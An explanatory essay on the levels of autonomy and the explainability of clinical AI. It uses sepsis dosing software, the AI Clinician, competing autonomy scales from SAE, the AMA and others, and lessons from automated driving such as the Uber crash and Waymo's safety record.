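# Explainability and levels of autonomy in clinical AI

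## What clinical AI decides, and the terms used for it

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in data about a patient and produces something a clinician would otherwise have to work out, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a drug dose. Most of it advises clinicians, but some of it changes a treatment or issues a prescription before any clinician has approved the step. A system's autonomy is how far it can act without that approval. Its explainability is how much doctors, nurses and patients can learn about the reasons for its output. How much autonomy a system should have and how explainable it should be are separate questions, though people often argue about them as if they were one.

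A 58-year-old man who weighs 70 kilograms has pneumonia and has developed sepsis, in which the body's disordered response to an infection damages its own organs. His blood pressure remains low despite plenty of intravenous fluid, so he now needs vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. He is therefore in septic shock. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) reports that more than 40 percent of patients with septic shock die in hospital. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), from the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), give starting points for his treatment: at least 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours (2.1 liters for him), norepinephrine as the first vasopressor, and an initial target of 65 millimeters of mercury for his mean arterial pressure. After that, someone has to decide every few hours,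 for days, how much more fluid and vasopressor to give him.

Suppose the hospital has software that uses his record to calculate both doses every four hours. At two in the afternoon, it calculates that he should get less fluid and more norepinephrine. In one arrangement, the two numbers appear on a screen and, if the doctor on duty agrees, a nurse resets the pump. In another, the numbers go straight to the pump, which changes the doses. The model, its training data and its output are identical in both cases. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) uses the same contrast, between dosing software whose recommendation clinicians can review and dosing software that changes the dose itself.

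Errors have different consequences depending on whether the software advises a doctor or controls the infusion pump. Habli and colleagues give a realistic example. An electronic record cannot capture all the fluid a patient loses, so the software may recommend more when anyone at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. A doctor can reject the recommendation if it appears on a screen, but if the software controls the pump, the fluid runs in until somebody notices.

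### Assistive and autonomous systems

An *assistive system* informs or recommends, and a clinician makes each decision. An *autonomous system* makes decisions that take effect without a clinician approving them first. A pump that adjusts a drug without prior approval is autonomous in this sense, even if an anesthesiologist watches it the whole time, ready to stop it. Such a pump is also a *closed-loop system*, a device that repeatedly measures a patient's state and adjusts treatment in response. Festor and colleagues describe prototypes that control sedation or blood pressure this way during surgery, while the anesthesiologist sets the target.

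Other papers use these terms more loosely. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems* (Denecke and Baudoin, 2022) counts tasks that a machine performs under human supervision as assistive and reserves "autonomous" for systems that act with minimal or no human interaction, which would make the watched pump assistive. Papers also differ on the AI Clinician, a research system for dosing in sepsis. Habli and colleagues call it assistive because a human makes the final decision, while *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) describes its dosing suggestions as "semi-autonomous." When judging a real product, it is more useful to look at what happens between the output and the patient than at the label.

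A clinician using an "assistive" system may still delegate part of the thinking to it. Habli and colleagues point out that a doctor who decides whether to give a suggested dose has handed over the interpretation of the data behind it.

### Why treatment is harder to judge than diagnosis

A diagnostic system produces a claim about what is wrong with the patient, while a treatment system produces a choice about what to do. Software that looks for strokes on brain scans is diagnostic, and US regulators have approved some of it. Later scans and specialist opinion can usually settle whether a patient had a stroke, so investigators can check the software fairly directly and count its errors.

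There is no agreed correct answer for how much fluid to give the man with septic shock. If his circulation is still poor after the first 30 milliliters per kilogram, the SCCM panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital, and rates the certainty of its evidence as low. Two doctors could give him very different amounts and both be following the guidance. This is partly because the goals of treatment conflict. A large volume of fluid may improve his heart's output now but, as Festor and colleagues note, raise his risk of kidney failure later.

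The effects also take different amounts of time to appear. Blood pressure responds almost at once and the kidneys respond over hours or days, but it may take weeks to know whether the patient will survive. A patient dosed every four hours for three days goes through 18 rounds of dosing. If he dies, it may be hard to tell which round was a mistake, or whether any was.

The patient gets one dose of vasopressor at two o'clock, and no record can contain what would have happened on another. Looking up patients who got the other dose helps only if they were otherwise like him, and often they were not, because doctors give more vasopressor to sicker patients. A scan, by contrast, stays the same whatever a program makes of it, so investigators can run ten programs on it and compare them. A program also cannot learn dosing through repeated practice on a simulated patient, the way programs learn computer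 games. Festor and colleagues observe that medicine lacks a simulator faithful enough for this, and trial and error on real patients is unsafe and unethical.

### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Most medical AI comes from *supervised learning*. The developer collects examples labeled with the right answer, such as photographs of skin lesions marked benign or malignant, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. For sepsis, the label could be whatever treatment the doctor ordered. The model would then learn to prescribe like the doctors in the records, including their bad habits, because this kind of imitation ignores how the patients fared. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* (2022) points out this limitation.

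*Reinforcement learning* trains a model to choose the sequence of actions with the highest total reward, rather than to copy labeled answers. The standard medical example is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built it from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, using 80 percent for training and the rest to choose among candidate models. For each patient, they took 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results, age and earlier illnesses, in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis.

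They first used a clustering algorithm to sort these four-hour snapshots into 750 groups of similar patients. Each group is a *state*, and the model treats everyone in it alike. Two further states stand for discharge and death. The possible *actions* are 25 combinations of doses, made from five levels of fluid (from none to more than 530 milliliters in four hours) and five of vasopressor (from none to more than 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute). The team then counted how often each combination, given in each state, led to each of the other states. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the model can only choose doses that doctors gave reasonably often.

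The *reward* was plus 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and minus 100 if not. Nothing along the way earned anything. What the algorithm looks for is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and it finds one by calculating the value Q of taking action *a* in state *s*:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. T is the probability of reaching s′, estimated from the counts. R is the reward for reaching it, which is zero until the end of the stay, and V is the value of being in s′ if the policy chooses all later doses. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. The team set it at 0.99, so an outcome 18 steps away keeps about 83 percent of its weight.

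In an invented example, one dose moves patients in a given state to a better state worth 60 in 80 percent of cases and to a worse one worth minus 40 in the other 20 percent. The average is 40, and after discounting Q is 39.6. A second dose moves the same patients to the better state in 60 percent of cases and to the worse one in 40 percent, which gives a Q of 19.8. The policy therefore selects the first dose. The algorithm starts from a random policy, calculates the values under it, switches every state to its best action, and repeats until nothing changes.

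The finished policy is in effect a table with 750 rows, each giving a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. When Komorowski and colleagues applied it to 79,073 admissions in a separate American database, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor on average than the doctors had given. Patients would have received vasopressors 30 percent of the time under the policy, compared with the actual 17 percent.

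These design choices directly determine some of how the AI Clinician would treat the man with pneumonia. It has no target blood pressure. It also has no memory of earlier states, so, as Habli and colleagues warn, it could recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice. Its reward covers only survival, so a survivor who needs dialysis for life scores the same 100 as one who leaves the hospital well. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) argued that survival is what matters to patients and that treatment aimed at short-term numbers such as blood pressure can worsen later survival. This is a fair defense, but it is a judgment about what to value, which the developers made long before any doctor saw a recommendation. They also wrote that the system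 was "nowhere near ready" for closed-loop use, since they had evaluated it only on old records.

### Explanation, transparency, trust and reliance

A doctor may want to know why an AI system recommends raising a patient's norepinephrine. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed the debate over explainability in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* and found no universal definition of the term. Writers also mix it up with transparency, interpretability and several other terms. The most useful official wording comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) defines *transparency* as the degree to which appropriate information about a device reaches the people concerned, including its intended use, development, performance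 and, when available, its "logic," meaning how it arrived at a result. It defines *explainability* as the degree to which a person can understand an account of that logic.

So a device can be fairly transparent and still leave the doctor's question unanswered. The AI Clinician's developers, for example, published their methods and code, along with an analysis of which variables mattered most to its choices across all patients. But they could not offer a *case-level explanation*, an account of why the system gave a particular output for a particular patient. Komorowski and colleagues conceded in their 2019 reply that their analysis did not extend to individual patients.

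Blackman and Veerapen also rightly object that many arguments for explainability equate unexplainable AI with automated decision-making. A model that nobody can interpret may only display a number on a screen, while a simple rule such as "if pressure falls below 60, raise the dose by a tenth" can control a pump without anyone's approval.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define *trust* as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is a behavior, such as using the dose the software suggests. A doctor may trust the software but have no time to open it, or doubt it but accept its dose because other patients are waiting. A survey of how much clinicians trust a system is therefore weak evidence about how they use it.

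Some philosophers would not use the word "trust" for clinical AI. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) sets out their argument that we trust colleagues, who take on commitments and can betray them, whereas an algorithm has no commitments and can only be reliable. One reply is that trusting software can simply mean relying on it while checking it less. This narrower meaning is enough for most clinical purposes, and it shifts the question from how people feel to how much checking they can safely give up.

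The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions with advice that was sometimes wrong. When their own answer was wrong and the software's was correct, they switched to the software's answer in 139 of 1,384 cases. When their own answer was correct and the software's was wrong, they kept their own in 487 of 569 cases. They seldom changed their answers in either situation, and did so less often when the advice was correct (about 10 percent) than when it was wrong (about 14 percent).

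### Who sets the level of autonomy

A *level of autonomy* specifies, on a graded scale, who decides, who monitors and who takes over when the system cannot handle a situation. Several parties help set the level, starting with the developer, who states the device's intended use. That statement should make clear whether the device is meant to inform a clinician's judgment or replace it. It should also define the *operating domain*, meaning the patients, conditions, drugs and settings in which the system may work.

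A regulator then decides whether the evidence supports that use. The FDA is still working out how to do this for generative AI, which produces text and images. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, outlines a possible framework with two axes. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, one axis starts with output that directs nobody, then moves to output that directs an action, action under professional supervision, and finally full autonomy. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output.

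Hospitals also influence how much autonomy a system has in practice. A hospital can have doses shown on a screen even if the regulator would allow the system to send them directly to the pump. It also decides how many patients each nurse covers and who responds when the system signals that it needs human help. Festor and colleagues argue that a system's level of autonomy makes sense only relative to its task and surroundings. The same dosing software carries different risks in an intensive care unit with a nurse a few steps away than on a general ward at night.

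Formally, the clinician makes the final decision in each case, but workload and habit affect how much the clinician actually decides. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A doctor who approves every suggested dose without reading it has in effect made an assistive system autonomous. No developer or regulator chose that level of autonomy, and the hospital may not know about it.

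MedTech Dive reported that by August 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which do not use generative AI. Pilots in Utah are testing software that prescribes. The FDA's discussion paper, which was open for comment until October 19, proposes no change in policy.

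## Placing a system on a scale of autonomy

Dividing systems into assistive and autonomous misses important differences between them. A pump that an anesthesiologist watches throughout an operation and a program that renews prescriptions overnight are both autonomous, but they need very different supervision. Several groups have therefore proposed scales with more levels, most of them modeled on the one engineers use for automated driving.

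### The driving levels

SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, first issued its scale, J3016, in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has six levels, from 0 to 5. A summary table from the first edition, *Automated driving* (2014), separates the levels by who does the driving, who monitors the road and who is the *fallback*, meaning the person or procedure that takes over when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was built for. The last column gives those conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. They correspond to a clinical system's operating domain.

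At level 0, the driver does everything. The system handles steering or speed at level 1 and both at level 2, while the driver watches the road and steps in when needed. At level 3, the system does all the driving under defined conditions, including watching the road, and the person has to drive only after an alert or an evident malfunction. At level 4, the conditions are still limited, but the system also provides the fallback, so the car stays safe even if the person ignores a request to take over. Level 5 extends this to all conditions in which humans can drive.

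SAE International (2016) notes that a system able to do all the driving may be unable to perform the fallback, which can mean either continuing to drive or bringing the car to a state of minimal risk. Similarly, a drug-dosing program may choose good doses for hours but have no safe course of action when the line that measures blood pressure comes loose.

Some of SAE's conventions are useful in medicine too. The level belongs to the feature in use, not to the whole car. A person's role is what the design expects of them, so a driver who stops watching the road under cruise control is still the driver. Systems that only inform or warn fall outside the scale because they do none of the driving. SAE states that its document is not a safety standard. A level describes who should do what, so a badly made level 2 system can be more dangerous than a good level 4 one.

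The 2021 edition from SAE International lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms. Medical authors have kept the word and given it several meanings.

### How the medical scales differ

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak (2020) proposed an early medical version in *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short statement from Harvard's program on AI in medicine. They wanted a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. Their scale keeps the division into assistive and autonomous systems and adds grades within it. The grades depend on who monitors the patient and responds, which decision-maker is available as a backup, and how specific the medical field, health system and population are. At level 3, a clinician serves as the backup. At level 5, the system works by itself in any medical setting. Bitterman and colleagues thought this unlikely to be safe in the near term, because every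 new field and population needs its own clinical evaluation.

Festor and colleagues use five levels, from 0 to 4, and illustrate each with drug dosing. Level 0 is standard care, the baseline for judging the others. At level 1, the doctor treating the man with septic shock can see the recommended dose of norepinephrine and is free to ignore it. At level 2, the software changes the dose while doctors continually check it. At level 3, nobody watches continuously, but the software can alert a doctor when its uncertainty is very high. At level 4, the software changes the dose with no human backup, which Festor and colleagues considered unrealistic in 2021 and perhaps never desirable in health care.

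At level 3, the software must also detect situations in which its output may be wrong, because no person is looking for them. Festor and colleagues give the example of ventilators that adapt to the patient in order to speed up weaning from the machine.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has a different purpose. It maintains the codes that US doctors use to report their services, and its taxonomy helps applicants word new codes for services that use AI. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the responsible panel revised in May 2026, classifies software by its output. Assistive software provides relevant data without deriving a score or classification and without drawing conclusions. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, but leaves the conclusion to someone else. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches conclusions without a physician's concurrent involvement.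 It comes in three levels:

- Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician or other qualified professional decides whether to implement it.
- Level II software must allow a reasonable opportunity to stop the impending action before it happens, for example through an alert.
- Level III software starts the action automatically, and the action continues unless a professional intervenes. The AMA still expects a physician to review performance, typically over several interventions.

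In this scheme, "autonomous" describes how the software reaches its conclusion. A program that only displays a recommended dose is therefore autonomous at Level I, even though a doctor must agree before anything happens. Under most other definitions, it is assistive. The word "autonomous" in a billing code does not necessarily mean that the product acts by itself.

Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* describes how David Lyell, a researcher there, avoided this problem by splitting the category in two. "Autonomous information" covers devices such as a heart monitor that interprets the rhythm for a clinician to use. "Autonomous decision" covers devices that make the decision in a clinical task, such as a screening system for diabetic eye disease. When that system reports a positive finding, a general practitioner can refer the patient without reading the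 retinal photographs.

Anyone quoting an AMA level should also check which version of the taxonomy it comes from. Discoveries in Health Policy's *AMA CPT* (2026), a post on a policy blog, reported in June that the old and new texts were both online and that Google led to the old one. In the older text, AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), Level II software "initiates" options and offers a chance to override them. The new text describes its output as a recommendation that someone can stop before it takes effect. According to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, feedback showed that applicants needed clearer boundaries, especially between the assistive and augmentative categories. That boundary still takes careful reading, since assistive output may use the phrase "risk for" while a "risk score" is augmentative.

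*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the operating domain. It defines a "clinical operating domain" by setting, type of patient, procedures, available imaging or other methods, contraindications and "reversibility window," roughly the time in which someone can still undo the action. A poor plan for orthodontic aligners leaves time for correction, but drilling into bone does not. Children may need a narrower domain than adults because their teeth and faces are still growing and they move more during imaging.

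Shujaat's levels run from L0 to L5. L1 software highlights findings or saves time, and L2 software makes recommendations that need approval. L3 software carries out a task that the dentist starts and supervises, with a checkpoint before any irreversible step. L4 software runs a series of steps and passes exceptional cases to a clinician to decide, which is called *escalation*. L5 software works from start to finish without real-time supervision, and people review its work afterward.

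As with cars, the level applies to each function rather than to the whole product. In Shujaat's example, software that outlines the anatomy on a scan for a dentist to confirm is at L2, while the robot that then guides the drill along the approved path is at L3, even if one company sells both as a single product. The framework is one author's proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether two people using its checklist would assign the same level.

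Lined up by what the software may do, the five scales number the same arrangement differently:

| What the software may do | SAE International | Bitterman and colleagues | Festor and colleagues | AMA | Shujaat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag or measure something for a clinician to interpret | Off the scale | Assistive | 1 | Assistive or augmentative | L1 or L2 |
| Recommend a treatment that a clinician must approve | Off the scale | Assistive | 1 | Autonomous, Level I | L2 |
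| Act unless a clinician vetoes the action in time | No counterpart | No clear place | 2 or 3, depending on who watches | Autonomous, Level II | No clear place; L4 is closest |
| Act while a human watches continuously | 1 or 2 | No clear place | 2 | Autonomous, Level III | L3 |
| Act unwatched, with a human taking over on request | 3 | 3 | 3 | Autonomous, Level III | L4 |
| Act without human backup in a limited domain | 4 | 4 | 4 | None; Level III expects oversight | L5 |
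| Act without human backup everywhere | 5 | 5 | None | None | None |

The most dangerous disagreement between the scales is over level 3. On the SAE scale and the one from Festor and colleagues, a human no longer has to watch the system continuously at level 3. At Shujaat's L3, the dentist still supervises and can interrupt at any moment. A manager who read about one scale and bought a product classified on another could remove a supervisor the product depends on. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-level scale for medical AI agents, on which level 3 is the highest and means running whole clinical workflows with minimal oversight. Zhu, Tian and colleagues found no current system that fully reaches it.

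The top levels conflict too, so a level is informative only when its scale is named. A car at SAE's level 5 can drive anywhere a human could, whereas a system at Shujaat's L5 is confined to a highly restricted domain, such as a remote screening unit. The scale in the FDA's discussion paper may add another set of levels.

### Who is responsible at level 3

Festor and colleagues' table has a column for who makes the final decision and bears the burden of responsibility. The entry is "Human" up to level 2 and "AI" from level 3. This is a proposal rather than a legal rule. It comes from a short paper on safety assurance by engineers and doctors, who cite no statute or court decision for it.

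The column also combines making the final decision with answering for it. Software can make the final decision, in the sense that nobody else reviews a dose before the patient receives it, but only a person or an organization can answer for it by explaining it to a family or paying compensation. Other authors divide responsibility differently. Shujaat proposes that the clinician and the system share it at L3 and that institutions take on more of it at higher levels. Bitterman and colleagues would ask whether the error was made by the AI or by the clinician after stepping in as backup. Macquarie University reports Lyell's view that decisions made with such devices should always remain the clinician's responsibility.

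These arguments are about what would be fair, but legal liability depends on the law where the harm occurs. Festor and colleagues' proposal is most convincing as a point about design. If a hospital tells a doctor that she doesn't need to watch the pump, it cannot reasonably blame her for missing what the pump did.

### Questions to ask about a product

Since the labels conflict, it is safer to ask about the arrangement directly. SAE's distinctions turn into four questions that work for any clinical product, provided the buyer asks them separately for each function:

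1. Whose act makes the order take effect? There may be a click or signature without which nothing reaches the patient. If a clinician has to supply it after considering the case, the function is assistive. If a program or a timer supplies it, the function is autonomous.
2. Who watches, and how often? The answer should name a role, say how many patients that person covers, and give an interval. "Clinician oversight" could mean someone at the bedside or a monthly audit.
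3. Who takes over, and how fast? What matters is the time from the alert to a competent person taking control, compared with how quickly the patient could come to harm. The seller should also say what the system does in the meantime.
4. For which patients? This covers age, conditions, other drugs and setting, and whether the system itself can tell when a patient falls outside those limits.

A seller who answers only "Level 2" has not answered any of these questions. For the man with septic shock, a satisfactory answer might be that the doctor on duty confirms every change, a nurse checks his blood pressure continuously and can return the pump to manual control within a minute, and the software will not run for patients under 18.

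### Four hard cases

An emergency department might use software that flags possible sepsis, with nurses starting the antibiotic protocol after every alert. The system is assistive by design because a nurse starts the treatment, and under SAE's convention she keeps that role even if she has stopped checking the alerts. But this classification gives little indication of the danger. Festor and colleagues expect a malfunction at level 1 to have minimal impact, since the team makes its own decisions and could work without the software, but when nurses act on every alert, false alerts also lead to antibiotics. The hospital should record the system as assistive in design and autonomous in practice.

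Nurses following every alert is a problem if no one would stop a wrong one. A record of full compliance doesn't prove this, because all the alerts so far may have been correct. If the hospital requires nurses to follow the alerts, the system is autonomous by design as well as in practice, because the nurse carries out the software's decision much as a pump would.

A closed-loop vasopressor pump with an anesthesiologist present is easier to place. It acts autonomously under continuous supervision, which makes it level 2 for Festor and colleagues and L3 for Shujaat. If the anesthesiologist leaves to help in another room, the pump is level 3 only if it can recognize trouble and summon someone in time. Otherwise it is a level 2 system with nobody supervising it. The chair of the car engineers' J3016 committee likewise said "There are no in-betweens!" when rejecting labels such as "Level 2-Plus"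 in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021).

A fifth question is who chose the goal. When the clinician sets the pump's target, the pump works toward it much as an assistant would. Festor and colleagues consider software autonomous in a deeper sense when it does not work to a precise human specification. A pump that holds mean arterial pressure at 65 millimeters of mercury and a pump running the AI Clinician's policy, which has no pressure target, could have the same supervisor and the same stop button. The second does far more of the doctor's job, and its supervisor would find it harder to notice a mistake because the screen shows no target to compare with the patient.

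Suppose software renews a prescription for a daily blood pressure tablet on Monday, the pharmacy dispenses it that day, and a doctor reviews the renewal the following Monday. By then the patient has taken seven tablets. The review can prevent the eighth, and it may reveal a mistake the software is making in many patients, but it cannot count as approval. The system is autonomous, even if its seller truthfully says that a physician reviews every prescription. On Festor and colleagues' scale, it is level 3 if it sends doubtful cases to a clinician before prescribing and level 4 if it has no human backup. It also fits the AMA's Level III, which allows for oversight across many actions. How much the week's delay matters depends on the reversibility window. It matters little if the patient has tolerated the tablet for years, but a great deal if a newly prescribed drug could damage the kidneys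 within days.

The last case is a recommendation that takes effect unless someone vetoes it. At 2:00, the dosing software displays a message that it will raise the norepinephrine dose at 2:10 unless the doctor objects. She is putting a breathing tube into another patient and never sees the message, so the dose goes up. The system is autonomous because the order took effect when the timer ran out, without her approval. The software's log would be the same if she had read the message and agreed.

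This arrangement corresponds closely to the AMA's Level II, but the AMA doesn't specify how many minutes count as a "reasonable opportunity." Ten minutes may be plenty in a quiet unit where one doctor has six patients, but too short at night when she covers thirty. The system would become assistive if the default were reversed so that nothing happened until the doctor accepted, even with the same model and nearly the same screen. The man with septic shock would then keep his old dose until she was free to look.

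## Testing the comparison with automated driving

Medical authors who borrow the driving levels often borrow an argument with them:

1. Driving sets stricter requirements for a system as the human's role shrinks.
2. Medicine resembles driving in the ways that matter.
3. Medicine should therefore set stricter requirements as the clinician's role shrinks.

Much of this case appears in *Self-driving doctors?*, an article by Rubens, a technology executive at Philips Healthcare, which sells imaging software. Rubens pointed out that mistakes can kill in both fields. Limits on the type of exam or the patient's condition could correspond to a car's "driving modes," and a clinician's review to a driver's supervision. Rubens also hoped that standard levels would open different regulatory paths, which a vendor has an interest in.

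The claim about driving is only partly true. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had no safety standards for automated driving systems at the time. It invited developers to submit self-assessments. Sixteen had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Operators of driverless cars now have to report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, and a state can take the cars off its roads. Both measures apply to cars already in traffic, and neither is a test that a car must pass beforehand.

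The conclusion can be better justified without relying on what car regulators do. A driver who watches the road can catch the system's mistakes. If nobody is watching, the system has to be good enough by itself, whether it controls a car or an infusion pump. Automated driving is useful to medicine for its experience with the details.

### Operating domains and human benchmarks

If an automated system has a defined operating domain, a regulator can narrow that domain without banning the system. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, from the state's freeways but not from city streets. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone on November 5 and that the next day another tried to get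 past highway patrol vehicles that were controlling traffic. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing on freeways elsewhere with specialists behind the wheel. A regulator could similarly bar the use of dosing software in patients with kidney failure and still allow its use in everyone else.

Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes similar incidents in April and May, a pause in freeway rides and a recall of nearly 3,900 cars in June. The November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action. A map shows the car where the freeway is, but a construction zone can appear overnight, and the car has to detect it. Similarly, software approved for adults with septic shock can easily check a patient's age but may not detect that his blood pressure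 is falling because he is bleeding internally.

Driving also offers a sensible benchmark in how people perform without the system. Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 82 percent fewer causing any injury. That is about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

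Waymo did this analysis itself, but it explains its methods and uses crash reports that others can check. The human figures come from police records, which miss many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the figure for all injuries to allow for the estimated 32 percent that go unreported. It doesn't adjust the figure for serious injuries, which, if anything, makes human drivers look safer than they are. The main limitation is that the benchmark excludes freeways, where California found the cars an "imminent hazard," so the results don't show whether the cars are safer than people there.

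Even within city driving, a very good average can hide a specific fault. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA was examining 2,895 Waymo cars that might drive past stopped school buses. Most of the violations had happened after the company said it had finished installing a software fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency is also investigating a January collision in which a Waymo car hit a child. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it inferred from a low overall error rate that dosing software is safe in pregnancy, or assumed without checking that an update had fixed a known fault.

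### A supervisor with little to do

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was working toward level 4, but during tests an operator had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and with each change it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second at that point, to guard against false alarms and to let the operator take control. The display gave the operator no alert. She was streaming a video on her phone, had spent nearly a third of the trip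 looking down, and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had thus made the operator the fallback without making sure that she could do the job. The NTSB identified her inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed the company for poor risk assessment and for failing to guard against complacency. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

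Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB, citing research on aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring, explains that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Supervision can therefore become less effective as a system becomes more reliable. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a doctor watching clinical AI to make it safe, since clinicians are prone to automation bias too. A doctor who catches the dosing software's errors in its first month may miss them a year later because the software has improved.

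After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. A hospital could copy the staffing and the shift limit fairly easily. Monitoring attention would be harder, because a doctor can look at the right screen while thinking about another patient.

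An alert helps, but people still need time to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 129 studies of how long drivers took to resume control, almost all of them in simulators. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers improved by about a second between their first and second takeovers in an experiment, so results from practiced volunteers probably understate how long drivers would take in a first real emergency.

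*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across these studies, with means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The range partly reflects how much time drivers had. In the slowest case, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and did not rush. The average is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give, because crashes come from unusually slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. Quick takeovers can also be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

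Liang and colleagues found no takeover time that applies to all situations. They suggest looking at the *takeover buffer*:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

The time budget is the time between the warning to the driver and the system disengaging. The buffer is the part of that time left over once the driver has taken control. It should be positive but small, since a driver may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm. If it is negative, the driver takes control too late.

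The same subtraction works for a pump. Suppose its pressure sensor fails and the patient can safely go three minutes without a correct adjustment. A nurse reaches the bed in one minute but needs another four to work out what the pump has been doing. The buffer is minus two minutes, but a hospital that counted only the walk to the bed would have calculated plus two. Drivers can see much of what they need through the windshield, whereas a clinician taking over an infusion may have to read several hours of the patient's record.

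### Where the comparison breaks down

A car in trouble can often pull over and stop, which is usually safer than driving on. Stopping can still cause problems, and CBS News mentions Waymo cars shutting down during a power outage in San Francisco. Stopping norepinephrine could kill the man with septic shock within minutes. Keeping him on the last dose is safer at first but becomes more dangerous as his condition changes. Pausing a daily blood pressure tablet for a day usually matters little. "Fail safe" therefore has no general meaning in medicine. Somebody has to define a safe state for each drug, and if that state lasts only ten minutes, a competent person must always be less than ten minutes away.

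Dosing errors are also harder to see than crashes, which leave damage and often witnesses. The harm from a wrong dose may look like the disease. If too much fluid harms the man's kidneys, his record will show kidney injury, which is common in sepsis anyway. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, cite an FDA estimate that only 0.5 percent of incidents involving medical devices are reported. If a manufacturer counted reported harms per million doses, as Waymo counts crashes per million miles, almost any product would look safe.

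Patients differ more than roads do, though roads differ too. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the company adjusts its comparison for where its cars drive. Adjusting for differences between patients is much harder, because medical records omit many of the differences that affect treatment. Morrell and colleagues note that studies also recruit narrowly defined groups, so their results may not hold for the more varied patients seen in practice.

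Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, use cars to illustrate three stages of AI in psychotherapy, from assistance to full autonomy. But they consider risk in therapy unusually dependent on context. One of their examples is a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder who is afraid to leave the house and lives in a high-crime neighborhood. The standard treatment is to practice going out, but a therapist has to judge how much of the fear is a symptom and how much is sensible.

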